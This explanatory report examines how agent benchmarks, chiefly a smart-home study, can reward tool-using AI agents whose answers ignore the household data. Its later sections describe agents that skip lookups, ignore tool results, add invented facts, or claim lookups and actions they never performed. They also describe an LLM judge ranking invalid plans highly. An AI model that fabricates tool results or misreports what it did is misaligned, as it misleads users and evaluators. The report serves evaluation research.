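# How agent benchmarks can reward answers that ignore the data: exact questions and open recommendations

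## Agents, tools and the two kinds of task

An AI agent is a language model that works through a request in steps and can call outside programs to fetch data or act. Shops use agents to look up orders, programmers use them to edit code, and researchers are testing them as assistants for the home. Developers measure agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Some tasks have one answer that anyone can check, such as the number of orders a shop took in May. Others ask for a recommendation or a plan, and many answers would be acceptable. An agent can fail at either kind by answering without looking at the data, but the failure may be much easier to spot in a wrong number than in a poor recommendation.

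### How an agent answers a request

A language model on its own only produces text. It has no access to a shop's order table or to the current setting of a thermostat, so the developer supplies tools: programs that the model can request by name, each with a description and a list of the inputs (arguments) it accepts. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's models, explains the procedure with a weather service:

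1. The developer's program sends the model a question about the weather in Paris, together with the description of a tool named `get_weather`.
2. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and gives "Paris" as the location.
3. The developer's program runs the tool and obtains a result, 25 degrees Celsius.
4. The program sends that result back to the model along with everything that went before.
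5. The model writes the sentence that the user reads, or makes another tool call.

The model never runs anything itself, as Anthropic's guide for the Claude models, *How tool use works*, emphasizes. It outputs a request, and other software carries the request out and adds the result to the text from which the model continues. This repeats until the model outputs no more tool requests. A task may take one call or a dozen, and a later call often needs the result of an earlier one.

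Under OpenAI's default setting, the model may make no tool calls, one or several, and a developer who wants at least one has to change the setting. Making no call is often right. Anthropic advises against using tools for translation or general knowledge, and recommends them when the answer depends on fresh data or data specific to one system. A request for bedtime advice could be either kind of task. General knowledge is enough for a magazine column on sleep, but advice for a particular bedroom may need facts about that bedroom.

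The full record of a run is its trace: the messages, tool calls, tool results and final answer. Anthropic's article *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also calls this a "transcript" or "trajectory", and distinguishes it from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. A flight-booking agent may say that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation. When the task is to answer a question or make a recommendation, there may be no such database change to inspect, and the final answer alone does not show whether the agent consulted anything.

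### An invented household

The example throughout is an invented household. Ines and Tom share a flat with a smart-home assistant. According to the household's records, the bedroom thermostat is set to 17 °C, Ines has asthma, and the humidifier is broken. One evening Tom asks the assistant what the bedroom thermostat is set to. A little later he asks it to suggest an evening routine.

The thermostat question is a closed task, which has one checkable answer. The routine is an open task, which has many acceptable answers but also many unacceptable ones. For example, a routine that depends on a broken appliance is bad even if it reads well.

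An agent that does its job might produce the two traces below. The tool names come from *PersonalHomeBench* (Bharadwaj, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the smart-home study behind the claim this report examines. The arguments and results are invented.

| Step | Closed task: the thermostat | Open task: the evening routine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `get_appliances_by_location(["Bedroom"])` returns a thermostat and a humidifier | `get_household_profile()` returns the ID numbers of two residents |
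| 2 | `get_appliances(["thermostat"])` returns a setting of 17 °C | `get_household_member_info(...)` returns two profiles, one of which mentions asthma |
| 3 | Final answer: 17 °C | `get_owned_appliances()` returns the thermostat, humidifier, air purifier, lights and speaker |
| 4 | | `get_appliances(["humidifier", "air-purifier"])` returns a fault for the humidifier and normal operation for the purifier |
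| 5 | | Final answer: run the air purifier from nine, dim the lights at ten, avoid scented products, and have the humidifier repaired |

An agent that reads no records might answer the thermostat question with 21 °C, which is a common room temperature but the wrong number. It might also admit that it cannot tell, which is honest but leaves Tom without an answer. Asked for a routine, it might suggest dimming the lights at nine, running the humidifier, lighting a lavender candle, putting on quiet music and leaving phones outside the bedroom. That advice would suit many homes, but in this one the humidifier does not work, and a scented candle is a poor choice because strong smells can bring on asthma symptoms. Tom will discover that the humidifier is broken when he tries to turn it on, but he may never connect any symptoms from the candle with the assistant's advice.

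### Grounding and correctness

An answer is grounded when it rests on facts that the agent retrieved from its environment, rather than on what is generally plausible. An answer is correct when it agrees with the truth. The two properties usually occur together, which makes it easy to treat one as a sign of the other, but an answer can have either property without the other.

Suppose the agent skips the records and happens to guess 17 °C, which is right. The answer is correct but ungrounded, and the same habit will give a wrong answer as soon as somebody changes the setting. Or suppose Tom has turned the thermostat up to 20 °C by hand, but the record still shows 17 °C. An agent that reads the record and reports 17 °C gives a grounded but incorrect answer, and the fault is in the record rather than the agent.

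In *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) counted how often answers were correct or supported by the retrieved evidence, but not both. They wrote 1,680 questions about the records of a simulated retail business and put them to ten language models, which gave 16,800 answers. They compared each answer with the correct one. A separate model, which did not see the correct answer, checked whether the retrieved evidence supported every claim in the answer.

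| | Supported by retrieved evidence | Not supported |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 42.0% | 0.9% |
| Incorrect | 24.7% | 32.4% |

Correct answers without support were very rare, with only 148 in all. That makes sense because the business is simulated, so no model could have learned its order figures in training. Almost a quarter of all answers were supported but incorrect. Such an answer can report real figures for the wrong product, for instance, or leave something out. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026), a study of memory systems for agents, describes how an answer can be true to its sources and still omit items that the question asked for. It counts an answer as fully grounded only if source evidence supports every checkable claim. In its tests, 82.3% of answers from one system, SimpleMem, were fully grounded, and 73.6% were both fully grounded and correct.

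The proportions differ where a model may already know the subject. *PageRecall* (2026) tested a system that answers questions about scientific papers and cites the pages it used. An auditing model compared each answer with only the text of the cited pages and found support for 25 of 41 multiple-choice answers. When the researchers blanked the unsupported answers, accuracy fell from 0.902 to 0.537, a loss of 15 correct answers that lacked adequate support in their own citations. The sample is small, and multiple choice allows for guessing as well as prior knowledge. Even so, a high score on this test was poor evidence that the answers were based on the cited text.

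A similar gap appears with images. In *Composition, Not Conversation*, Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026) split pictures into layers, one object to a layer, and asked models to answer a question and name the layers that supported the answer. As questions needed more layers, the models' ability to name the right ones fell much faster than the accuracy of their answers.

Tom's two requests differ in this way. No training data covers his bedroom thermostat, so a guess will usually be wrong, as it would be for the simulated business. For the evening routine, an agent can work out most of a sensible answer from general knowledge without opening any records.

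It is easier to check whether evidence supports an answer than whether the model relied on that evidence. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) pointed out that a model can answer from its training and then cite a document that agrees. They call this post-rationalization, and they found that up to 57% of citations lacked genuine reliance on the cited document. Such an answer has support but is not strictly grounded, so the 42.0% in the table above is best read as an upper limit on answers that were both correct and grounded. A grounding failure is an answer that needed facts from the environment but is not based on them, even if it is correct. Skipping the lookup is the simplest of several causes.

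### How evaluators score answers

For a closed task, the evaluator stores the right answer in advance and a program compares the agent's answer with it. This check is easy to run and repeat, but a literal comparison can reject a correct answer because it is written differently. Anthropic describes a benchmark that marked 96.12 wrong because the stored value was 96.124991… Evaluators therefore tidy up both answers before comparing them, or use a language model to recognise rewordings. Bharadwaj and colleagues do both for their short-answer questions. An answer earns the point if the two texts match after tidying or, if they don't, if Gemini 2.5 Pro judges them equivalent in meaning. Under that rule, "seventeen degrees" would match a stored answer of "17 °C", but "21 °C" would not.

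Open tasks have no single stored answer to compare against, so evaluators commonly use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output. The judge receives the request, the answer and usually a list of criteria, and returns a rating or a ranking. In one of the two modes Bharadwaj and colleagues use for household plans, the judge takes the role of each resident in turn and scores the plan from 1 to 5, where 5 means highly personalised, safe and clear. LLM judges can handle answers in any form, but they are less repeatable than a fixed rule, and Anthropic recommends calibrating them against human experts.

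A language model judge can be about as strict as fixed rules when it has the right answer to compare against. Choi and colleagues scored 10,890 closed answers (numbers, dates, sets and names) both ways, and accuracy was 0.468 with fixed rules and 0.473 with the judge. Tom's evening routine has no single right answer, so its rating depends on the criteria and on how much information about the home the evaluator supplies. A judge without the appliance records cannot tell that the humidifier is broken. It can still assess whether the routine is calm, clear and well organised, and the routine from the agent that read nothing meets all three criteria.

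### Two meanings of "proactive"

Much of the writing on this subject distinguishes reactive from proactive agents, and "proactive" has two meanings that matter here. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Agent*, use it for an agent that starts a task without an instruction. If John emails the user to suggest a meeting, a proactive agent detects this and offers to schedule it, while a reactive agent waits until the user asks. In their formal version, the agent takes in recent events, the user's activity and the state of the environment, and outputs either a proposed task or nothing. They test the agent's judgement about when to step in. The user accepts or rejects each proposal, and proposing nothing counts as a success when the user needed no help.

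Bharadwaj and colleagues use "proactive" mainly for tasks that involve "open-ended, subjective decision making", and "reactive" for questions about the household with a fixed correct answer. They have two proactive tasks: ranking appliance features by their relevance to a household, and writing a plan that coordinates several devices. They add that such tasks test whether an agent can act without explicit prompts, which is close to what Lu and colleagues mean by the word. But in the planning task, the model is explicitly instructed to produce up to three programs of device actions, so it does not have to work out whether help is wanted.

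Tom's request for an evening routine is proactive only in the smart-home sense, because he asked for the routine. If the assistant detected the humidifier fault and offered, unasked, to book a repair, that would be proactive in the sense of Lu and colleagues. An agent could also announce the thermostat setting unprompted, which takes initiative even though anyone can check the setting. Initiative and openness are separate properties, and "closed task" and "open task" refer only to openness.

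Bharadwaj and colleagues claim that when an agent fails to consult its data on a closed task, the failure is usually visible as an error message or a wrong answer. On an open task, they argue, the same agent can still produce a fluent answer that scores well, so there may be serious failures even when few errors are visible.

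## The smart-home study behind the claim

The claim comes from an appendix to PersonalHomeBench, a smart-home benchmark that Bharadwaj and colleagues published in April 2026 and revised in May. They compared how models performed with a household's whole record in the prompt and when they had to fetch facts through tools. Every model did worse with tools on closed questions, but the scores on open tasks were mixed, and the argument about hidden failures is only one way to read them.

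### The households and the five tasks

The benchmark covers 1,100 households and 9,168 task instances. The main results come from text records that a language model generated. Each record lists the residents with their ages, habits and preferences, the pets, the appliances and sensors in each room, memories of past events, the weather and what is happening now. A smaller part uses 100 scenes that a contractor filmed in real homes, where participants acted out daily routines, health problems and accidents.

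Three of the tasks are reactive:

- In Information Grounding, the model answers a question about the record, such as what Tom's bedroom thermostat is set to.
- In Counterfactual Reasoning, it answers the same question under a hypothetical change. If Tom had turned the thermostat up by two degrees, the answer would be 19 °C. If the humidifier stood in another room, it would still be 17 °C.
- In Multiple Choice, it picks one of five options. The four wrong ones are meant to be plausible, for example a real setting from a different room.

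The two proactive tasks are open:

- Feature Recommendation is the ranking task. The answer key orders ten appliance features, of which three are highly relevant, three relevant and four less relevant.
- Plan Generation is the planning task. Each program in a plan has one to five steps, and each step names an appliance, one of its features and the settings to use. A program for Ines and Tom might start the air purifier's `enable_allergen_mode` at nine in the evening.

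Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, generated the questions and the answer keys. The "correct" ranking of features is therefore one model's output, though the prompt required a reason from the household record for each position.

### The whole record or a set of tools

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested seven models: GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-OSS-20B, Nemotron3-Nano-30B and two sizes of Qwen3. Some can reason for longer or shorter before they answer, so the seven models were tested in eleven configurations.

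The study tested each configuration under two conditions. In the first, which the results table labels "No Tools", the prompt contained all the household information and the model only had to reason about it. The label is easy to misread as meaning that the model had no data. In the second, the prompt left out the household information, and the agent had up to 15 turns to get it with tools such as `get_household_profile` and `get_appliances`. The study didn't test models with neither the information nor the tools, so it doesn't measure how well they would score from general knowledge alone.

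The prompt for the tool condition also included the instruction "Use the fewest tool calls possible," which may have kept the agents from getting some information they needed. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that prompts discouraging unnecessary calls also suppress necessary ones. The instruction applied to both closed and open tasks, so it can't by itself explain a difference between them, but it makes the study a poor guide to how much an agent would look up without that instruction.

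### Closed questions: accuracy fell for every model

The table gives accuracy in percent for five of the eleven configurations, first with the whole record and then with tools.

| Configuration | Information Grounding | Counterfactual Reasoning | Multiple Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.6 → 77.5 | 80.7 → 72.9 | 93.8 → 85.8 |
| GPT-4 | 77.9 → 73.8 | 73.5 → 62.9 | 86.3 → 79.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 81.2 → 69.6 | 74.0 → 63.3 | 89.2 → 75.2 |
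| Qwen3-4B | 75.0 → 56.4 | 67.5 → 45.5 | 86.7 → 65.1 |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 75.7 → 32.6 | 71.0 → 36.4 | 90.3 → 57.0 |

The other six configurations also lost accuracy on all three tasks. Reasoning helped the small Qwen model slightly when it had the record but hurt it badly when it had to use tools.

The benchmark has two versions of each question, one with people's names and one with ID numbers, and the table above uses the names. On the ID version of Information Grounding, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4 both answered 99.8% of questions correctly when given the whole record, but 76.9% and 74.3% with tools. Since the models could answer almost all of these questions once they had the facts, most of the errors with tools must have come from getting the facts or carrying them through the conversation.

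The results on the counterfactual questions fit this explanation. Accuracy fell even when the hypothetical change did not affect the answer, and for most models it fell more on those questions than on the ones where the answer changed. This is good evidence for the first half of the claim, that an agent's score drops when it fails to obtain the right data for a closed question.

### Feature Recommendation: a good first choice and a poor order

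The main score for Feature Recommendation is MAP@1 (mean average precision at rank one), which is based only on the feature the model ranked first. Tools lowered this score slightly, from 0.297 to 0.287 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 0.270 to 0.247 for GPT-4 and from 0.258 to 0.216 for Qwen3-4B.

By the formula in the paper, a ranking scores 1 if its first feature is relevant and 0 if it isn't. A mean of 0.297 would then imply that even the best model chose a relevant feature less than a third of the time. The standard deviations suggest otherwise. If every ranking scores either 0 or some maximum *c*, the mean *m* and the standard deviation *s* must satisfy

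*s*² = *m*(*c* − *m*), and so *c* = *m* + *s*²/*m*.

With *c* = 1 and a mean of 0.297, the standard deviation would be 0.457, but the paper reports 0.104. Putting 0.104 into the second equation gives *c* = 0.333. All 24 pairs of means and standard deviations in the paper give values of *c* between 0.332 and 0.334. The scoring program probably divided by the number of relevant features, which is three, while the printed formula divides by one. This is an inference, because Bharadwaj and colleagues do not mention a ceiling of 0.333, but it would also explain why their scores rise when they count more than the first position.

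If the highest possible score is one third, the scores have to be multiplied by three to get the share of cases in which a model put a relevant feature first. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, that share is 89% when it was given the whole record and 86% when it had to find the information itself with tools. For Qwen3-4B, the figures are 77% and 65%. The first choices would then be much better than they look in the paper, and most would still be good with tools.

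The rest of the ranking was less accurate. A second score, the rank error, adds up how many places each of the three most relevant features is from its ideal position. A perfect ranking has an error of 0.

| Configuration | Rank error, whole record | Rank error, tools |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.98 | 9.01 |
| GPT-4 | 3.21 | 10.21 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.47 | 10.76 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 3.59 | 19.52 |
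| Qwen3-30B | 3.49 | 21.81 |

Ordering ten features at random would give an average error of 11.3, and the worst possible order would give 21. Gemini's error with tools is therefore not far from that of a random order, although its first choice was usually good. Qwen3-30B's error is higher than any complete ordering of ten features can produce. Either the models ranked more than the ten features in the answer key, or the score includes a penalty for features that an agent left out. If it includes a penalty, part of the increase comes from incomplete lists, which a simple check of the output would catch.

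Without the record, the agents did much worse on rank error, though MAP@1 alone would suggest that they coped well. This is the study's clearest case of a headline score hiding a large loss on an open task. The rank error doesn't show whether the agents skipped the data, read the wrong data, or had the right data and formatted the list badly.

### Plan Generation: popular plans that would not run

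Bharadwaj and colleagues scored plans in two ways. One was plan validity, the share of steps that use a real tool or feature name and well-formed arguments, which shows whether the steps are in a form the home's software could accept. A step that switches on Ines and Tom's broken humidifier could pass this check if it names the feature correctly. A sensible step for the air purifier would fail if the agent invented the feature's name.

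The other score comes from an LLM judge, again Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the main results, the judge received the residents' profiles, a description of the situation and eleven plans, one from each configuration. It ranked the plans for the household as a whole and for each resident. A configuration's win rate is the share of cases in which its plan ranked first. With eleven plans, a configuration no better or worse than the rest would win about 9% of the time.

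| Configuration | Win rate, whole record | Win rate, tools | Validity, whole record | Validity, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.0% | 35.4% | 0.795 | 0.030 |
| GPT-4 | 19.3% | 22.3% | 0.869 | 0.022 |
| GPT-4o | 6.1% | 5.1% | 0.836 | 0.023 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 9.7% | 7.4% | 0.753 | 0.343 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 10.0% | 5.5% | 0.725 | 0.415 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 8.5% | 4.4% | 0.698 | 0.413 |
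| Qwen3-4B | 8.1% | 2.0% | 0.664 | 0.001 |

With tools, only about 3% of the steps in Gemini's plans were valid, yet its plans came first more often than any other model's. GPT-4 was second, with 2% of steps valid. GPT-OSS-20B's plans were by far the most likely to run, but each of its three configurations won only 4 to 7% of the time. Together the three won 17.3%, still less than GPT-4 alone, so their low ranking was not just the result of similar plans splitting the wins.

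The results for GPT-4o and Qwen3-4B show that low validity was not an advantage in itself. The judge's ranking had little to do with validity because the judge's instructions list safety, energy use, comfort, routines and convenience, but not whether the steps would run. The judge also received no separate list of appliances and their features to check the steps against.

Win rates also can't show whether plans got better or worse when the agents switched to tools, because they only compare plans written under the same condition. Gemini's rise from 12.0% to 35.4% may mean that its rivals' plans got worse by more than its own did. In addition, the eleven win rates in the whole-record column add up to 102.7%, when by definition they should add up to 100%.

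A reflection experiment allows a more direct comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro revised its plans after reading the judge's feedback, and the judge scored the plans on its 1-to-5 scale instead of ranking them.

| Input | Judge's score, before → after | Validity, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 3.38 → 3.52 | 0.030 → 0.428 |
| Video | 3.25 → 4.24 | 0.405 → 0.496 |

Validity rose about fourteenfold for text while the judge's score rose by 0.14 points, whereas for video validity rose by less than a quarter and the score by a full point. Although the scoring instructions for this version mention feasibility and correct use of appliances, the judge gave an average of 3.38, between "adequate" and "good", to plans in which almost no step was valid. Gemini was revising its plans to satisfy this same judge, so the higher scores afterwards are weak evidence that residents would have liked the revised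 plans better.

### What low validity can and cannot reveal

The collapse in validity could have more than one cause, so it doesn't prove that agents ignored the household's data. An agent that never called `get_appliance_features` might well have had to guess what the features are called, and its guesses would mostly be wrong, but agents can produce invalid plans in other ways too.

For GPT-OSS-20B at high effort, mean validity with tools was 0.414 and the standard deviation was 0.483. The largest standard deviation possible with that mean is 0.493, which would occur if every plan were either entirely valid or entirely invalid, so most plans must have been close to one or the other. Gemini's figures show the same pattern with tools but not with the whole record. Scattered mistakes in individual steps would have left many plans partly valid. The pattern suggests a cause that affects a whole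 plan at once, such as never looking up the feature names or writing the plan in the wrong format.

Format problems are a real possibility in this study. Bharadwaj and colleagues report that medium-sized models often added text outside the required structure, and they left this output unrepaired to test the models as they come. Gemini's validity with tools was 0.508 on text descriptions of the filmed scenes but 0.030 on the main text households. The tools were similar in both cases, so the near-zero figure can't be a general property of planning with tools.

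The study shows that a judge of this kind can prefer plans that the home's software would mostly reject, which matters to anyone who uses such a judge as the only score. It does not show that the judge prefers plans written without looking at the data, because that would require knowing what each agent looked up.

### The argument from error counts

The claim appears in Appendix F.1, an analysis of failed tool calls. Bharadwaj and colleagues sorted the failures by type and plotted how often each occurred for every model and task. The most common type was the execution error, a call that the tool can't carry out. Typical causes were a nonexistent resident ID, an appliance the household didn't own, or a skipped step, such as asking for an appliance's status without first getting the list of appliances. Calls with missing arguments and calls with arguments the tool doesn't accept were the next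 most common. Invented tool names were rare. They conclude that models often choose the right tool but use it incorrectly.

These errors were frequent on the three closed tasks and much less so on Feature Recommendation and Plan Generation. Bharadwaj and colleagues argue that the lower frequency on these open tasks is misleading. They reason that an agent has no plausible way to answer a closed question correctly without calling the tools, so its mistakes show up, whereas it can write a recommendation without calling them. They infer that agents on open tasks often did not ground their answers in the data and gave narrow or impractical advice, and they describe the result as "an inverse relationship between error visibility and failure severity".

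The argument is right that a low error count is no evidence of competence, since an agent that makes no calls can't make a faulty one. The evening routine with the lavender candle, for example, would log no errors. But the argument then treats few lookups as the actual reason for the low error count, when they are only a possible reason.

The number of errors depends on how many calls an agent makes and how often they fail. Suppose an agent makes four calls for each closed question, two of which fail, and eight calls for each plan, one of which fails. It has half as many errors per plan as per question, even though it makes twice as many calls. Distinguishing this from bypassing requires the number of calls.

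Bharadwaj and colleagues chart those numbers elsewhere in the paper and report that open tasks generally led to more tool calls than closed ones. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the argument, in which the agent answers without consulting anything. Open tasks must have had fewer errors per call, possibly because the calls were easier. `get_household_profile` and `get_owned_appliances` take no arguments, so an agent can't leave one out. `get_member_memories`, which an agent may need for a detailed question about one resident, takes a resident's ID, a search phrase and the number of results. All eight sample call sequences in the paper start with `get_scene_summary`, which also takes no arguments.

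More calls also don't prove that the agent based its answers on the data. An agent planning Tom's evening could fetch the scene, the residents and the list of appliances without checking the humidifier. It could also read that the humidifier is broken and recommend it anyway. The comparison covers open tasks in general, so heavy tool use in planning might hide light use in ranking features, where the agent can order a list by what the names suggest. Some form of bypassing may well have been common, but the authors inferred it from error counts, and their call counts are at least as consistent with an agent that looked at a fair amount of data and used it poorly.

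One example plan in the paper illustrates the problem. A woman unrolls a yoga mat in front of the television. The plan adjusts the picture and sound, turns on the air purifier's allergen mode, suggests a smoothie of banana, protein powder and almond milk, and ends with a calming display on the screen. It reads well and would suit many people, but a reader can't tell from it whether the household had almond milk or whether the agent checked.

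### Severity, the judge and the human check

The study doesn't measure the severity of failures, meaning how much harm they do if someone acts on the output. Validity treats a misnamed feature on a coffee machine the same as one on a smoke-filled oven, and the judge's scores combine safety with comfort, routine and energy use. Another printed plan responds sensibly to a possible burn at the stove by switching off the burner and displaying first-aid advice, but then dims the lights to create a calmer mood. Dim light might make a burn harder to treat, and the study has no scale for rating that harm. The inverse relationship in the claim is therefore a hypothesis about harm, based on a difference in error counts.

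Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the tasks, judged the plans and competed against the other models. A judge may favour text that resembles its own, and a ranking key that Gemini wrote may suit Gemini's way of ranking. The authors partly allow for this by leaving Gemini out when they mark the best results in their table. Favouritism alone wouldn't explain why GPT-4 won 22.3% of the time with almost no valid steps, or why Gemini won only 12.0% with the whole record, well behind GPT-4. The mismatch between win rate and validity would remain without Gemini's plans, but the size of Gemini's lead is less trustworthy.

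Four human annotators also checked the judge's scores and reasons. Each reviewed 100 plans and marked whether they agreed with the judge fully, partly or not at all. (A footnote describes two sets of 50 plans with two annotators each, which would be 50 plans per person.) Agreement was high, with no case of complete disagreement. But the annotators saw the judge's verdict before giving their own, which makes agreement more likely than if they had scored the plans independently. They also worked from summaries of the scene and the house, without the record of tool calls, so they could tell whether a verdict seemed reasonable but not whether a plan was based on anything the agent had retrieved.

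### Tests on newer models

GPT-4 was released in 2023, and the newest models in the study are from 2025. Nobody appears to have repeated the study on later models, but two benchmarks from 2026 partly overlap with it.

*SMH-Bench* (2026) is the closest match. It contains 1,100 tasks in simulated homes with up to 135 devices, and it also compares models that receive a summary of the home in the prompt with agents that must query the home. Its 13 models include GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It does not show the same general loss of accuracy with tools. Only two models did worse with tools, and the average change across all tasks ranged from a loss of 1.3 points for GPT-5.4 to a gain of 15.1 points for Qwen3.5-9B.

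On factual questions about the home, the nearest equivalent of Information Grounding, ten of the 13 models improved with tools. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 85% to 92%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 94% to 88% and GPT-5.4 from 95% to 91%. The small Qwen3.5-4B went from 75% to 76%, while its predecessor, Qwen3-4B, had dropped from 75.0% to 56.4% in the earlier study. Newer models may not fully explain the better results, because the two benchmarks use different questions and tools, and the agents in *SMH-Bench* start with a list of rooms and devices. The results do show that tools don't always cause the large losses that Bharadwaj and colleagues found on closed questions.

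*SMH-Bench* has no open recommendation task, so it can't show whether such tasks hide failures. *RecToolBench* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses that question more directly. It gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, vague requests for products and places, such as accessories to go with an earlier purchase. Each of the 1,288 tasks has a target item that the user would want. A program checked whether the tool calls were valid and ran without error, and an LLM judge with access to the full trace scored how well the tool results supported the recommendation.

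On the hardest tasks, which mix parallel and successive calls, the models did well on the automatic checks but found the target item much less often and had much lower grounding scores. Capable newer models can thus make tool calls that run without trouble and still recommend the wrong thing, which supports the idea that poor recommendations can come with few visible errors. Chen and colleagues found that the models had trouble choosing suitable search terms and combining results from several steps. The results don't support bypassing as the reason for the poor recommendations, because these agents did call their tools.

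## The ways an answer can fail to rest on the data

The agents Chen and colleagues tested called their tools and still recommended the wrong things, so a missing lookup can't be the only reason an answer fails to rest on the data. An agent can also ignore what a tool returned, add facts that no tool returned, or claim a lookup it never ran. These failures can produce very similar answers, so an evaluator usually has to read the trace to tell them apart.

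### Four kinds of grounding failure

- A skipped lookup: the answer needs a fact from the environment, a tool could have supplied it, and the trace contains no executed call that did.
- An ignored result: a call returned the fact, but the answer contradicts it, or leaves it out where it should have decided the answer.
- An added fact: the agent made the call, but the answer also states something about the environment that appears in no tool result and that the user never mentioned.
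- A claimed call: the answer presents a statement as the result of a lookup that the agent never ran.

In Ines and Tom's flat, where the thermostat setting is 17 °C and the humidifier is broken, they might look like this:

| Failure | Answer about the thermostat | Advice in the evening routine | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped lookup | "It is set to 21 °C." | "Run the humidifier at nine." | No call for either appliance |
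| Ignored result | "It is set to 21 °C." | "Run the humidifier at nine." | Results give 17 °C and a humidifier fault |
| Added fact | "It is set to 17 °C and drops to 15 °C at midnight." | "Run the air purifier, which has a new filter." | Results give 17 °C and a working purifier, with no schedule and no filter date |
| Claimed call | "I checked the thermostat, and it is set to 21 °C." | "Your appliances are all working, so run the humidifier at nine." | No call for either appliance |

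An agent that skips a lookup can give exactly the same answer as one that does the lookup and ignores the result. The difference matters to developers because a prompt that demands more lookups won't help an agent that already has the right number but reports a different one.

A check of the final answer can miss an added fact when the part it checks is correct. For example, an agent may correctly report a setting of 17 °C but invent a midnight schedule, which only a comparison with the tool result would reveal. Agents can also invent a value when the tool returns nothing usable, a failure that *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) examines.

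In a claimed call, the agent skips the lookup but says its answer came from one. This misleads Tom more than the other three failures because it gives him a reason to trust the number. Agents can also make false claims about actions, such as saying they dimmed lights that are still at full brightness.

### ToolFailBench: how often each failure occurs

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) counted these failures in 19 models. The benchmark has 1,000 tasks, divided equally among finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. The model needs a tool for 750 of them. The other 250 are controls that ask for common knowledge, and the model should answer them directly even though the tools are available.

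For tasks that need a tool, the simulated tools return values a model is unlikely to guess. A stock-price tool might return $247.83 when a model would guess about $180 from its training data, so an answer of $180 can't have come from the tool.

A program labels each run using fixed rules, which mainly check whether the trace contains an executed call and whether the returned value appears in the answer. Two LLM judges, Qwen3.5-397B and GLM-4.7, also label each run, and the majority label is used. The judges can recognise paraphrases, and together they overruled the program in 8.4% of cases.

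The benchmark reports six rates:

- Tool-Skip Rate = tasks without a valid executed call ÷ tasks that need a tool
- Result-Ignore Rate = tasks where the model called the tool but did not use the result ÷ tasks that need a tool
- Output-Fabrication Rate = tasks where the model called the tool but added invented details ÷ tasks that need a tool
- Clean Tool-Use Rate = tasks where the model called the tool and used the result faithfully ÷ tasks that need a tool
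- Unnecessary-Tool-Use Rate = controls where the model called a tool ÷ all controls
- Control Accuracy = controls answered correctly without a call ÷ all controls

Each run gets only one label, so the first four rates add up to 100%. Claimed calls count as skips, so they have no separate rate. The table gives percentages for six of the models, including the best and the worst.

| Model | Clean use | Skipped | Ignored | Fabricated | Tool call on controls |
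|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3 | 11.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3 | 15.6 | 4.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 79.1 | 14.2 | 5.5 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0 | 18.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6 | 24.2 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 77.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3 | 20.6 | 30.4 | 1.6 | 98.4 |

Skipping was the most common failure in 18 of the 19 models. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, which more often called the tool and then ignored the result. Its tendency to ignore results is stronger than the table suggests, because a model can only ignore a result it has obtained. Llama-3.1-8B made a valid call on 79.4% of tasks (100 − 20.6) and ignored the result on 30.4% of all tasks, so it ignored 38% of the results it obtained. The same calculation gives 2% for Grok-4.3.

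The skip rates include more than skipped lookups. The judges are told to apply the skip label to a model that refuses to answer, although an agent that admits it can't tell Tom the temperature hasn't given him an ungrounded answer. They are also told to apply it to a model that writes a call as plain text, which the software never runs. Both judges also apply it when the model never calls the expected tool, even if it calls another one. Llama-3.1-8B appears to have skipped a fifth of the tasks that needed a tool, but it called one on nearly every control, so it more likely made malformed calls or chose the wrong tool.

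On the other hand, the prompts encouraged good behaviour. In the finance prompt, the model is instructed not to answer from memory and to treat the tool's result as "ground truth". Agents without such instructions might do worse. The models still ignored the most results in finance. Under the fixed rules alone, excluding the two Llama models, the median model ignored 12.2% of results in finance and 0.7% in cybersecurity. Soni suggests that familiar figures such as share prices compete with the returned value. The program and the judges also agreed least on finance tasks, so scoring errors may account for part of the gap.

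### Results from tools that never ran

Two smaller models, glm-4-9b and mistral-7b, made no valid calls on the tasks that needed a tool, and Soni left them out of the ranking. The software that reads the calls may have been part of the reason mistral-7b had no valid ones. Several of the two models' answers still began with "Per" and the name of a tool, followed by plausible values. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a similar pattern in models that had to answer in a fixed format. Some of them produced text labelled "Simulated Web Search Results" instead of searching.

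*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) measured how often this happens. It tested thirteen models with simulated tools for weather, calendars and medical records. Most models did 200 tasks, and three did 50. A program flagged a run as fabricated if no tool had returned anything but the answer still asserted a result or action that depended on a tool. It did not flag refusals, empty answers, placeholders or statements of what the model intended to do. This definition covers more than claimed calls in the strict sense, since "It is 31 °C in Mumbai" would count even without mentioning a tool.

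The counts come from an experiment in which Gurram also replaced one argument of the first call with a wrong one, such as Manchester instead of London. That change can't explain the fabrication, because a run without calls had no argument to replace.

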